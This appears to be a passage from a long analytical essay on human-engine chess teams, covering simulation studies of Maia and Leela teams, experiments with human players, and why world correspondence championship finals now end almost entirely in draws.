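Maia is far from an exact imitation of human players. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that the original Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves people played in one large set of online blitz positions, and that their own Maia-3 predicted 57.1%. Neither model accounts for the clock. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that does, which beat Maia-3 by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 in severe time trouble.

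The team simulations use the original Maia, so they leave out the time pressure that hurt Kasparov in León. They also leave out most of what Edwards and Nielsen did, because Maia contributes a first impression of the position and never analyses a line with the engine.

### A team of two programs and a manager

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired the 1900-level Maia with Leela, which learned chess only by playing against itself. Leela also played without searching, and the researchers varied its strength by using different networks. The team played against Stockfish. In each position, Maia and Leela each proposed a move. If they agreed, the team played that move. If they disagreed, a manager chose between the two, as Althöfer did in 3-Hirn.

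One manager was a chess expert, Stockfish 14, which scored both moves and picked the higher. Another was a neural network that saw the position but not the proposed moves, so it could learn only which partner tended to do better in which positions. Its training repeated four steps:

1. The team played a set of games under the current manager, and the researchers recorded every disagreement.
2. They played each of these positions out twice, once after Maia's move and once after Leela's, with the current manager making all later choices.
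3. They trained the network on the results to predict the better partner from the position alone.
4. The new network became the manager.

Shoresh and Loewenstein estimated the most that any manager could achieve by building an "oracle" that could predict how both partners and the opponent would play. It played out one game after each proposed move, with the stronger partner making all the team's remaining moves, and then chose the move that led to the better result. A perfect oracle could score higher, but it would have to explore every possible sequence of choices, which takes too much computing.

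In the first experiment, the partners were almost equally strong and faced Stockfish 11 searching one half-move ahead. Each line-up played 1,000 games, starting from each of 500 openings once as White and once as Black.

| Line-up | Points from 1,000 games | Gain over Maia alone | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 351.5 | | |
| Maia alone | 399.5 | | |
| Team, expert manager at depth 1 | 477.5 | 78 | 20% |
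| Team, expert manager at its best | 501 | 101.5 | 25% |
| Team, trained manager | 543.5 | 144 | 36% |
| Team, oracle | 799 | 399.5 | 100% |

The trained manager's team was about 100 points stronger by the Elo formula than Maia, the better of the two partners. Choosing between the partners at random gave a score between those of Maia and Leela, so the gain came from the manager's choices and not from mixing two styles.

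The expert manager did worse than its strength would suggest. Stockfish 14 would have scored 942 points playing its own moves at depth 15, but no expert-managed team scored more than 501. This was partly because the manager could play only moves that Maia or Leela had proposed. Shoresh and Loewenstein add that the expert evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it could choose a move that was strong only with an accurate follow-up, which Maia and Leela then failed to find.

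They also conclude that knowing the partners matters more than knowing chess, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The test statistic they report for the trained manager's lead, 2.95, fits a comparison with the depth-1 expert. The manager led the best expert by 42.5 points, or about 1.9 standard errors if no games were drawn, which is just short of the usual threshold for significance. Draws would make the result somewhat stronger.

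### How much of the upper limit is hindsight

The oracle's score also may not show the large untapped synergy between human and machine that Shoresh and Loewenstein infer from it, because an oracle that sees how games will end would gain a great deal from almost any two partners. Suppose two moves are equally good, and each has an independent 40% chance of leading to a win and otherwise loses. A manager that knows both outcomes in advance wins 64% of the time, because it loses only when both moves lose. It then gets another chance at the next disagreement. Neither partner needs any special knowledge to produce this gain.

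The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the oracle's 399.5-point gain depends on Maia playing like a human. Running the same oracle with two different Leela networks would help answer that, but Shoresh and Loewenstein tested only pairs of Maia and Leela. If much of the oracle's gain comes from hindsight, the trained manager captured more than 36% of the gain possible without it.

### What happens as the engine gets stronger

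Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed and replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks. They strengthened the opponent as well, using Stockfish 14 at depths of 4, 7 and 10, so that Leela alone always scored about half the points.

| Opponent's search depth | Expert manager | Trained manager | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Synergy | Synergy, but less than the expert's | Large gain |
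| 7 | None | None | Large gain |
| 10 | None | None | Large gain |

With the weakest of the three Leela networks, the trained manager's gain was 2.18 standard errors. For two scores from 1,000 games each, the standard error of the difference can't exceed about 22 points, so the gain was at most 49 points, or about 35 Elo, compared with about 100 Elo for the equal team. With the next stronger Leela network, there was no gain.

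The simulated teams played far below the level of serious human-engine teams. Even the strongest Leela in the study only matched Stockfish at depth 10, which a modern computer reaches in a fraction of a second. Regan's judge searched to depth 19, and Edwards let his engines run for days. The experiment did not directly test partners that far apart in strength, but its trend gives no reason to expect synergy between them under this kind of manager.

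This may be because a manager learning from results sees few cases in which the weaker partner's move was better, among thousands in which the stronger partner was right. The oracle picked the weaker partner's move only occasionally, and Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that a small number of decisions account for most of that partner's value.

A simulation of cheating shows how much the timing of strong moves can matter. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had two copies of Stockfish play each other at a strength of 1500 and let a 3190-strength version choose a few of White's moves. Without help, White scored 51.5%. One strong move at a random moment made no real difference (51.2%), and five at random moments raised the score only to 58.5%. When a program chose the moment by estimating whether a better opportunity would come later, one strong move raised the score to 70.5%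 and two raised it to 82.2%. However, these moves came from a much stronger player, while a person working with a top engine is the weaker partner and may have no such moves to offer.

### Whether the manager could be a person

Shoresh and Loewenstein say that the human in a freestyle team forms an opinion about the best move and judges which partner is more reliable in the position. In their experiment, software does both. The result supports the idea that a weaker partner with a different style can contribute good moves. It doesn't show that a person would choose between the partners better than the trained network did, because the experiment didn't test people. It is better evidence that the choice can be automated at this level of play.

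The manager also learned something different from what freestyle players described. Nielsen and Nickel could name the positions their engines misjudged, such as distant pawn endings. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions in which the manager chose each partner and found only small differences in every feature they measured. A simple weighted sum of the features was useless as a manager because it always chose the same partner. A deep network using the same features produced synergy, with 470 points, but its rule was too complex to interpret.

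When the manager chose Maia, the team was ahead by an average of 5.5 points of material, slightly more than a rook, compared with only 1 point when it chose Leela. The manager may partly have learned that Maia was better at finishing games that were already going well. That would be a real advantage over a Leela that can't search, but it would be much less useful to a team whose engine can.

The study's trained network assigned higher attention scores to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although nobody had taught it how pieces move. From this, Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a person who knew no chess would probably fail as a manager. Attention scores are weak evidence for this, because they show how heavily a network weights each part of its input, not what its decision depends on.

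Shoresh and Loewenstein fitted the trained manager to one pair of partners and one opponent, so a new engine would require new training. The program took over the choice of moves, but the researchers still chose the partners, the openings and the goal of the training.

### Engines built for a weaker partner

A stronger engine isn't always the better teammate. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested this in two formats, with the 1100-level Maia as the weak partner:

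- **Tag team:** before each move, a coin toss decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. They can't consult.
- **Hand and brain:** the strong partner, called the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weak partner, the hand, chooses the move.

The opposing team consisted of Leela, at about 3050 Elo, and another copy of the same Maia. Hamade and colleagues built three engines to replace Leela on the first team. Tree searches ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations. Expector uses models of the other players to choose the move or piece type with the best expected result; in the tag team, it looks two half-moves ahead. Attuned is Leela trained further on games between mixed teams. Each match had 1,000 to 10,000 games.

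| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 4.5–12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The results for hand and brain are ranges because the paper's tables differ slightly. Attuned has two scores in ordinary chess because each format had its own version of it.

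All three engines lost heavily to Leela alone but beat it in team games. Expector won its tag-team games because its partner, Maia, played better than Leela's Maia did. Expector's own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. But its Maia lost only 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by Leela's Maia.

Some of that gain came from making the opposing Maia play worse. A version of Expector that only set problems for the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, and a version that only helped its own partner scored 57%. A team playing against an unaided top engine would have no weak opponent to exploit, so the 57% figure is more relevant.

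The engines' results also depended on how accurately they modeled their partner. In the tag team, Expector's score fell from 66.5% to 53% when its partner was the 1900-level Maia instead of the 1100-level one. It fell to 44% when the partner was a weakened Stockfish about as strong as the 1100-level Maia. Results with 23 models of individual Lichess players were more encouraging. Versions of Expector that used the general Maia closest to each player's rating had a median score of 53.3% and clearly won 18 of the 23 matches.

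These results are about making the best of a weak partner who has to make some of the decisions. They don't show synergy, which would require the mixed team to outperform Leela playing alone. Freestyle and correspondence players, however, can consult the engine on every move. If this lets them always follow up accurately, they have much less reason to avoid a strong move that is hard to follow up.

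### Experiments with real people

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested a similar idea with 20 players and 600 games. A program changed one move, and the person played the rest of the game. The researchers compared Stockfish's choice, the move that an imitation model predicted would work best for a player of that rating, and the original human move left unchanged.

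In simulations from random positions, the model's choice beat Stockfish's by more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 for players rated 2400. Detecting gaps that small with real people would have taken tens of thousands of games, so Narayanan and colleagues used only positions where they expected the model's move to be at least 20 points better.

For players rated below 2000, the model's move did significantly better than Stockfish's, and the lead exceeded 35 points in the lowest group. For players between 2000 and 2400 there was no difference, although the simulations had predicted the same 20-point gap. The imitation model had underestimated how well strong players would follow up Stockfish's moves. This is a reason for caution about the other simulations, since strong players are the most likely to contribute something to a modern engine.

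The advantage also depended on how often the program moved. In further simulations, moves chosen for a 2400-rated player worked better than Stockfish's only when the program made no more than about 5% of the moves. Above that share, Stockfish's moves worked better. A freestyle team that consults its engine on every move is well above it.

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 club players chose before each move whether to be the hand or the brain, with a 1500-level Maia as their partner. Against computer opponents close to their own ratings, the players won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. Neither the players nor Maia faced the same opponents alone, so the score can't show augmentation or synergy.

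The study is more informative about how people judge a partner. Players changed roles on about a third of their moves, and the moves after a change lost about 29% more value by Stockfish's evaluation. Changing roles may have disrupted their play, or they may have changed roles when the position was difficult. One player shifted to restricting Maia's options after Maia lost a knight early. Another became convinced that Maia was playing badly on purpose. The researchers had not told the players how strong Maia was, whereas Nielsen had long experience of Rybka's habits.

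Few experiments compare a team with both of its members. In a September 2026 survey, Ciancarini and Pareschi found that only 7 of 84 core chess studies from 2023 to 2026 measured synergy or complementarity between humans and AI, and none of the seven involved a language model. Their category also doesn't separate synergy from improvement over the unaided human, so even fewer studies may have compared the team with its better member.

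## Why correspondence games are now almost all drawn

Simulations can supply thousands of games, but only with a stand-in for the human. Correspondence chess has real players who use current engines and have weeks to think, and its results go back to before engines were useful. But almost all games are now drawn, and a draw gives little evidence of who played better.

### World championship finals since 1965

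The ICCF (2026) rules that took effect in January require every rated event to allow computers. A world championship final normally has 17 players, who all play each other once, for a total of 136 games. In most of the recent finals, each player has had 50 days for every ten moves.

Hans Berliner, an American computer scientist, won the 5th final in 1968 with 14 points out of 16, three points ahead of anyone else (Silver, 2022, *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*). That score requires at least 12 wins. In the 29th final, half a century later, all 17 players combined won 13 games.

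| Final | Winner's score | Decisive games | Excluding defaults, one player's mass resignation and a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th (1965–1968) | 14 of 16 | At least 12 | Unknown |
| 24th (2009–2011) | 11 of 16 | 35 of 136 | 32 |
| 29th (2015–2018) | 9.5 of 16 | 13 of 136 | 13 |
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 9 of 16 | 17 of 136 | 4 |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 8.5 of 16 | 10 of 136 | 0 |
| 34th (from December 2024) | Unfinished | 0 of about 57 | 0 |

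The counts for the 24th and 29th finals come from the crosstables in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. In the 24th, the last-place player lost three games by default. Excluding those games, about 24% had a winner, compared with just under 10% in the 29th. Most of the decline therefore came before Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020.

### The 32nd final: 17 decisive games and one ordinary win

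The final that Edwards won had 17 decisive games, four more than the 29th, but Steffen Bock of Germany lost 13 of them. He drew his other three games, according to the crosstable printed with Edwards's 2023 article. Edwards's notes, which jacksontomas reposted, say that Bock accepted a draw and almost immediately afterwards resigned all his remaining games. Edwards first assumed that Bock was ill, and thought the reason might never come out. A reader in the US Chess Federation's forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of the lost games through Stockfish and found that the final positions were even. Bock's 13 losses are not evidence about anyone's play, so the higher number of decisive games doesn't show a break in the trend.

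Excluding Bock's games leaves 120. *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a forum post that tallies the event, counts four decisive games among them, while The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counts "exactly one plain vanilla decisive result". Both counts are right, because the other three wins had unusual causes.

| Winner | Loser | How the game ended |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Edwards | Miroslav Michalek | Michalek entered the wrong move and lost a piece at once |
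| Horácio Neto | Francisco Pessoa | Pessoa resigned on the day of Bock's resignations |
| Michel Lecroq | Thomas Schwetlick | Schwetlick allowed a checkmate in an otherwise even position |
| Sergey Osipov | Thomas Schwetlick | Osipov won in 46 moves |

Edwards, a rival for the title, suspected that Pessoa had deliberately lost his game to a fellow Portuguese player, but a protest filed after Bock's resignations was unsuccessful. The missed checkmate could arguably count as an ordinary loss, but any engine would have shown the mate, so Schwetlick probably failed to check the move or entered it wrongly. Either way, players won about 1% of the 120 games by outplaying an opponent.

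Osipov's win was hard-fought. He gave up a rook for a bishop on move 20, and on move 35 he let Schwetlick promote a pawn to a queen because he was playing for mate. Schwetlick resigned when he was only a pawn behind. Edwards thought that Schwetlick had chosen a dubious line of the Benoni, a risky defence. If so, a human decision by the loser contributed to the one ordinary win.

Edwards, Lecroq, Osipov and Neto all finished with 9 points. The tie-break added the scores of the opponents each player had beaten to half the scores of those he had drawn with. All four had beaten Bock. Edwards's other win was against Michalek, who scored 8 points, while the other three had each beaten someone who scored 7.5. Edwards therefore won the title with 68.25 tie-break points to his rivals' 68. Silver praised Edwards's play but concluded that technical issues had decided the event more than pure skill.

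### The 33rd and 34th finals

*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and 10 wins in the 33rd ICCF World Championship final. All ten wins followed the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, and nobody won a game by playing better. The forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Jouni, 2023) shows that the players had finished 55 games by 27 November 2023, all draws. Dronov died on 7 December, and by the end of the month nine of his opponents had a win.

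Dronov had drawn six games by then. Those six opponents also drew all their other games and finished with 8 points. The ten who still had a game in progress against him finished with 8.5 and shared the world title. Two of the ten, Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba, had drawn with each other in 15 moves, one moving a bishop back and forth and the other a queen.

The ICCF has since changed its rule. If a player dies during an individual event, adjudicators now normally decide the unfinished games, provided the player had made a move and had not already lost a game on time in that event. If adjudicators had ruled Dronov's ten games draws, all 17 players would have tied.

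The 34th final began with 15 players because the ICCF could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part. In August, Tani (2026) reported in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws". Tani doesn't explain why qualified players declined. Entries for the championship's preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, so interest has not collapsed at that level.

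Draws are nearly as common outside the finals. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the rate at around 98% in many tournaments. In the US Chess thread, Alex Relyea recalled an event with 54 draws and one win, and wrote that draws were frequent even among players rated perhaps 400 points below the finalists. The rate may be even higher in the finals. If 2% of games had a winner, the chance of no wins in the 126 games played to a result in the 33rd final would be about 8%. Adding the 57 or so games from the 34th lowers that chance to 2.5%, but that final is only half completed, and quick draws finish first, so its results so far overrepresent draws.

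### Why nobody wins

Nobody has proved that chess is a draw with best play, but strong players have long believed it. The Spectator quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, as writing that all experts already conceded the point. If so, a player can win only if the opponent makes one or more mistakes that together turn a drawn position into a lost one. When Steinitz won his title in 1886, 75% of the games in the match were decisive, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. Those players had no engines at the board, so better human play alone can raise the draw rate substantially.

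Engines took this much further. In the 32nd final the average game lasted 42 moves, or 84 decisions between the two players. If a single serious mistake always loses and nothing else does, a 2% rate of decisive games would mean that players make such a mistake about once in 4,200 decisions. At the 24th final's rate, in games of the same length, it would have been about once in 300.

Edwards gives three reasons for the draws: nearly everyone at this level has powerful computers, players have removed inferior openings from their repertoires, and they know how to defend when an opening goes wrong. He credits the enormous amount of time players spend working with their engines, rather than simply their having Stockfish. His account may be right, but the results can't confirm it, because a well-run engine and a person who never interferes with one would produce the same draws.

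Players also choose to draw. Before the final, Edwards estimated that the champion would need two or three more wins than losses. He decided to try for wins with White and play solid openings with Black, and all eight of his games with Black were drawn. His opponents evidently had similar plans. When he had White, three of them played the Petrov Defence and another played the Berlin, both known for being hard to beat. If everyone aims for a draw with Black, a player's only real chances to win in a two-year tournament are the eight games with White.

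### What a 98% draw rate can hide

Let D be the share of games that end in draws, and w the share of the decisive games that one side wins. That side's average score per game is

D/2 + w(1 − D)

If 98% of the games between two sides are drawn, a side that wins every decisive game scores 0.49 + 0.02 = 0.51. By the Elo formula, a 51% score corresponds to a lead of about 7 points, so no advantage can show up as a larger rating gap at that draw rate.

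A less extreme edge is very hard to detect. A side that wins three of every four decisive games averages 0.49 points per game from draws and 0.015 from wins. The total of 0.505 is half a point above an even score over 100 games. Individual results have a standard deviation of about 0.0705, so the standard error of the average after n games is 0.0705/√n. The edge of 0.005 equals two standard errors after about 800 games, of which the better side would be expected to win 12, lose 4 and draw 784.

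Even with 800 games, the edge would have only about a one-in-two chance of reaching the two-standard-error mark, because the observed result will fall below the expected one about half the time. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 1,600 games.

The same calculation for other draw rates shows how much information the games have lost:

| Draw rate | Elo gap if one side wins every decisive game | Games for two standard errors if it wins three in four |
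|---|---|---|
| 75% (close to the 24th final) | 89 | 60 |
| 90% (close to the 29th final) | 35 | 156 |
| 98% | 7 | 796 |
| 99% | 3.5 | 1,596 |

A finalist plays 16 games, so playing 800 would take 50 finals. At a draw rate of 98%, even a player who never loses has a 72% chance of drawing all 16 games. Results from a single final, or even a whole career of finals, can therefore hardly show who is the best player in the field.

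Differences in hardware no longer show in the results either. Jouni believed that Tansel Turgut, one of the ten champions of the 33rd final, was using a machine with two large server processors and 256 threads. Turgut drew every game he completed, as did opponents who presumably had much less computing power. Edwards wrote in 2023 that Russian players did poorly in the Correspondence Olympiad, a team event, mainly because sanctions had cut them off from high-performance computers. Yet three of the ten champions were Russian. Extra computing power may no longer help much, or it may still help in ways that the draws conceal, and the same is true of human skill.

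Every entrant in these finals is a human-engine team, so the results can't show whether a person improves on an engine alone, however many games are played. Edwards challenges anyone who thinks Stockfish on a laptop could draw against a correspondence player to prove it. But if the laptop did draw 16 games out of 16, that would show only that the human's advantage, if any, was too small to win a game.

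One would therefore expect a draw rate of 98% if the human adds nothing, but also if chess is a draw and the human adds something that almost never changes the result.

### Counting the pieces in a draw

Correspondence players have proposed many ways to get more decisive results. Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, would keep the rules of play but give unequal points for some draws. Under his system a win scores 5–0. A draw scores 3–1 in favor of the side with more material, or 2–2 if material is equal. ChessBase India's *Recap of Day 1*, a report on a 2024 rapid match that used the system, gives the values as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. ChessBase's *Surya Ganguly and Sam Shankland to play match with unique scoring system* explains the motive, which is that half a point each can seem unfair when a player with an extra piece has to settle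 for a draw by stalemate or repetition.

Nickel organised a correspondence test that uses the system as a tie-break. It began on 15 November 2025, with 13 players, 78 games and $2,000 in prizes from Rutar. Nickel warned that the first results would take months. The last two completed world championship finals took 28 and 33 months, and at that pace the tournament would end in 2028.

Rutar expects the scoring to increase White's advantage, making Black happy with a 2–2 draw and giving White a reason to avoid lifeless openings. If 40% of games ended 3–1, and one side got the 3 points in three-quarters of them, about 40 games would be enough to detect the difference between the sides. Each side would need to play White equally often, or the results would mostly reflect the advantage of moving first.

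It is less clear that extra material reflects better play. A reader of Nickel's article objected that the side with less material is sometimes winning, and that players would stop sacrificing material. Edwards's games support both sides. He was a pawn ahead at the end of his 119-move draw with Osipov, so Rutar's system would have given him 3–1 for two years of pressure. Against Cruzado Duenas, he avoided the engines' choice, an ending with an extra pawn. Rutar's system would have made that ending more attractive, because the pawn would have earned him 3–1 even in a draw.

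### Starting from a worse position

Engine tournaments such as the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) solved their draw problem by starting games from unbalanced openings. The ICCF is trying this too. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum discussion that Jouni (2025) started, another member pointed to a new event with TCEC-style openings for players rated around 2500. Harvey Williamson, one of the entrants, was glad to be in a tournament where "99% of the games will not be draws".

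If that forecast were literally true, the event would be no more informative than one with 99% draws. Suppose two equal players play the same opening twice, once from each side, and the favoured side either wins or draws. If the favoured side wins 99% of the time, the players nearly always win one game each, and only about 2% of these pairs of games leave one player ahead, compared with 50% if the favoured side wins half the time. The ideal opening is close to the boundary between a draw and a win, where a small mistake by either side can change the result.

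Another approach is to count every draw as a win for Black and compensate White. In September 2022 the Lechenicher SchachServer, another correspondence site, agreed to host trials in which Black got the full point for a draw but could not castle kingside. Nigel Robson played in the first trial and called the chess demanding and exciting in *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, a discussion started by jefk. He found White slightly easier to play but had too few results to judge.

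Such games are fair only if White wins about half of them. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo, said in the same discussion that the format had seemed almost perfectly balanced in tests a few years earlier, but that newer engines favoured White. He suggested barring White from castling queenside as well. Stockfish then evaluated the starting position at +1.00 after searching 34 half-moves, which on its current scale means White has a 50% chance of winning. The balance depends on how well the players attack and defend, so the rules may need adjusting again as engines improve.

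Others would change the drawing rules. Of the 119 draws in the 32nd final, 77 were by agreement, 25 by threefold repetition, and 17 by reaching a tablebase draw. Jefk proposed that a player who repeats a position for the third time should lose. Kaufman preferred a smaller penalty, such as giving that player a quarter of a point, and would also have a player lose if stalemated or left with a bare king. He thought these changes would greatly increase the number of decisive games, but pointed out that in correspondence chess even ten times as many might still be a tiny percentage.

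### Chess960

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, shuffles the starting position, which makes memorised openings useless. The ICCF has run Chess960 correspondence cups for more than a decade, and its 2026 rules add a Chess960 world championship. If prepared openings were the main cause of the draws, these events should produce clearer winners.

Correspondence Chess960 tournaments have not reliably produced a clear winner. Eight players shared first place in the ninth Chess960 World Cup, which ended in 2023. In June 2026 Iurii Koshmak won the final of the ICCF's 70th Jubilee Chess960 World Cup, a seven-player contest that had lasted almost four years. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026), a report on a Polish correspondence chess site, says the standings needed an additional tie-break, which favoured the player with the lower Chess960 rating. It also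 says that several players lost games on time during the preliminaries and the final, and that this significantly disturbed the results.

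## Whether the human contribution has fallen to zero

People who say humans no longer matter in human-engine chess can mean that the human makes the team worse, makes no measurable difference, or helps a little but no more than a bigger computer would. Each claim needs different evidence.

### Harmful, useless or replaceable

In the discussion that avturchin reposted in 2018, Gwern made the harshest version of the claim, that engines were bound to keep improving until the human became "a net liability". According to *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, a web page that applies the history of chess to other kinds of work, human intervention now "yields negative returns", because a person who overrides an advanced engine almost certainly makes a mistake. Showing this would require a test in which the same engine, on the same hardware and settings, scored better alone than with a person. No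 tournament has made that comparison. Human-led entries did finish three points short of an even score against engines in 2017, but two weak entrants more than accounted for the shortfall.

Cowen's 2013 post on Marginal Revolution is the usual source for the milder claim that the human makes no difference. He wrote that even the most talented people would have "strictly zero marginal product" beyond his flip point. He thought human attempts to improve on the engine in fast games might be noise. Supporting the claim requires enough games to rule out a human advantage of some stated size. The 96 games between teams and engines that Nickel published in 2014 are consistent with a human contribution of anywhere from zero to about 80 Elo points.

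In *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, a discussion with Kaufman (2021) and others, Jef Kaan (who posts as jefk) came close to the third claim when he wrote that correspondence chess, as a competition, might have been reduced "almost to a matter of hardware and software". (NNUE is the type of small neural network that Stockfish uses.) Someone who holds this view can accept that people still add something. The test would be to give an unattended engine more and more computing power until it matched the team, and then compare the costs. The human contribution also takes a lot of time. Edwards advises anyone who wants to compete at his level to retire first, because nobody can do it and hold down a job.

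### The copying argument

In an online discussion of "cyborg periods", the years in which people and AI together outperform either alone, one participant listed chess as a field where that period was over. A reader asked for evidence and reported finding little for or against. The reader also doubted that the human could do harm, since a person can always play the engine's suggested move. Another participant agreed, but argued that if the best the human can do is copy, the human's contribution is negligible, and a million dollars' worth of extra computing would probably help the team more.

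In the notation used earlier, the copying argument is that P(H+A) can't be lower than P(A). That is true only under four conditions:

| Condition | Games of about an hour | Correspondence games |
|---|---|---|
| The team's engine has the same hardware as the engine alone | Often false; Nickel lost his connection to an eight-core machine during a tie-break | True if the player can afford it |
| Consulting the person costs no computing time | False; ZackS argued while the clock ran | Nearly true, with about five days per move |
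| The person enters every move correctly | Sometimes false; a mouse slip decided a game in the 2007 final | Sometimes false; Michalek lost a piece this way |
| The person copies unless another move is at least as good | Hard to meet with little time to check | Easier to meet, but still a matter of judgement |

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, saw lost time as the main obstacle for human-engine teams. In the forum discussion *question to prof Hyatt*, from the time of Rybka 3, he predicted that a human with an engine would win "hands down" if someone could design an interface that didn't make the human lose time. He added that no such interface existed, which made correspondence chess the interesting case.

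Discipline is the hardest condition to satisfy. A player who wants to contribute has to depart from the engine's choice sometimes, and doing so gives up the guarantee of playing at least as well as the engine alone. Checking each departure with the engine restores most of that guarantee, but it doesn't protect against mistakes the engine can't detect.

The team also has to copy the right engine. In *… but they need to use their own brains!!*, a mid-2000s article in ICCF Amici, the correspondence player Simon Hradecky describes how he noticed that his opponent, Wladyslaw Król, relied on Fritz 8, and so steered a drawn ending towards a position that the program misjudged. Król made the rook exchange that Fritz rated well above the alternatives, and lost. Some other engines, including Chessmaster 9000, showed how to draw.

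Wins are so rare in correspondence chess that even rare entry errors can matter. Outside Bock's games, the 32nd final had four decisive games. An engine playing its own moves would have avoided two of the losses, and only one of the wins came from outplaying an opponent. The people in that final may therefore have lost their teams more points through slips than they gained through good decisions, although four games are far too few to be sure. Humans could be a small liability in correspondence chess even if they never wrongly overruled an engine.

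### Edwards and his doubters

Edwards rejects the idea that he and his rivals are copying engine moves. He writes that even with his two servers, "the machines are nowhere near powerful enough to make the moves", and that the best players don't hand that decision over. When an engine gives several moves nearly the same score, he calls it "daft" to play the top one automatically. He would rather study every grandmaster game with the same pawn structure and follow a plan. He challenges people who think they could draw against correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop to prove it.

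Alex Relyea suggested that the human might matter more in slow games. He wrote in the US Chess forum's *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* that an engine doesn't play much better after ten hours than after ten minutes, but a person can. If he is right, extra computing power is a poor substitute for the human, but Edwards's servers also shouldn't give him much of an advantage over a laptop. Yet Edwards says that high-performance computing is necessary to compete. These two defences of the human conflict unless the hardware matters mainly because it lets a person test more ideas.

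Hradecky's article describes a game in which he offered Jaroslaw Sawiniec a bishop on move 49. Every engine Hradecky tried recommended taking it, however long it searched, so a "postmaster", his term for a player who merely forwards the engine's moves, would have taken it and lost. Sawiniec declined and drew. The example would settle the matter if it were recent, but it shows only that a person could avoid such a loss at the time.

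Such examples go out of date quickly. In *"Strong ICCF players" What is your input into the game?*, SubhanKhan (2021) asked what the human still contributed. Another member pointed to an earlier discussion, but SubhanKhan objected that engines were now significantly stronger. The other member replied that the earlier answer still held, because it cited a game from 2019, and offered more recent examples. A world championship final takes more than two years, so by the time anyone can study its games, better engines have usually replaced the ones the players used.

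Computer-chess specialists take the draws as evidence that the engines are really playing each other. After the first 55 games of the 33rd final were all drawn, Jouni wrote that this was no wonder "when 17 SF [Stockfish] versions playing". Uri Blass, in the same thread, expected that the only win might come from a player miscopying the engine's move.

Blass doubted that the finalists played Stockfish's choice on every move, because there are often several ways to draw that Stockfish doesn't rate as mistakes. He believed that everyone checked their planned moves with it. This is compatible with Edwards's account of how he works, because he can have good reasons for choosing among a dozen moves with equal scores, and the choice may still not change the result. The disagreement is over how often such a choice turns a draw into a win.

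Mike Babigian, another specialist, took a position between the two camps. Replying to Kaan in *Centaur vs Unassisted Engine*, a forum thread from February 2021, he predicted that a top engine on good hardware, with endgame tablebases, would draw a very high share of hundreds of games against correspondence champions. But he thought the champions still won occasionally by leading opponents into openings that engines misjudge, and that these few wins separated the best players from the rest. Finding such a line takes enormous computing resources, and Babigian said he could put a hundred processor cores to work on one opening. In his account, human direction and computing power work together, since the person decides where to apply the computing.

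Results below the finals give Edwards some support. In *Purpose of correspondence chess in modern era*, Kaan relayed the account of a player who, after a year in ICCF events, still struggled even to draw against higher-rated opponents and concluded that the individual mattered. World championship preliminaries and semifinals also still produce decisive games, although everyone has access to the same engines. But these results compare one human-engine team with another, as Krakowski and colleagues did. The weaker players may be losing points that their engines would have kept on their own, and the stronger players may only be avoiding those losses.

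Accepting Edwards's laptop challenge wouldn't settle the dispute. Even if the laptop lost, the reason could be his servers rather than his judgement.

### How the claim spread

People doubted the human's value well before anyone had measured it. In *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, Chow (2010) told a mailing list for mathematicians that human-engine teams were losing their superiority because "the amount that the human can contribute keeps shrinking". Chow based this on the rise of the engine Rybka and cited no team results. In 2016 a follow-up on the same list, signed Tim, cited an interview with the correspondence player Leonardo Ljubičić and concluded that humans "do still have something to add" at the slower pace of correspondence chess.

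Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* reported Cowen's 2013 post with much less doubt than Cowen had expressed. It said a brilliant player with a computer could beat the best programs "until now", and it left out Cowen's exception for correspondence chess. It also credited Regan with finding that engines were overtaking the teams, but Cowen had cited Regan's data in the teams' favour and had taken the doubts about them from a forum. Regan and colleagues concluded in a separate 2014 study that engines had caught up.

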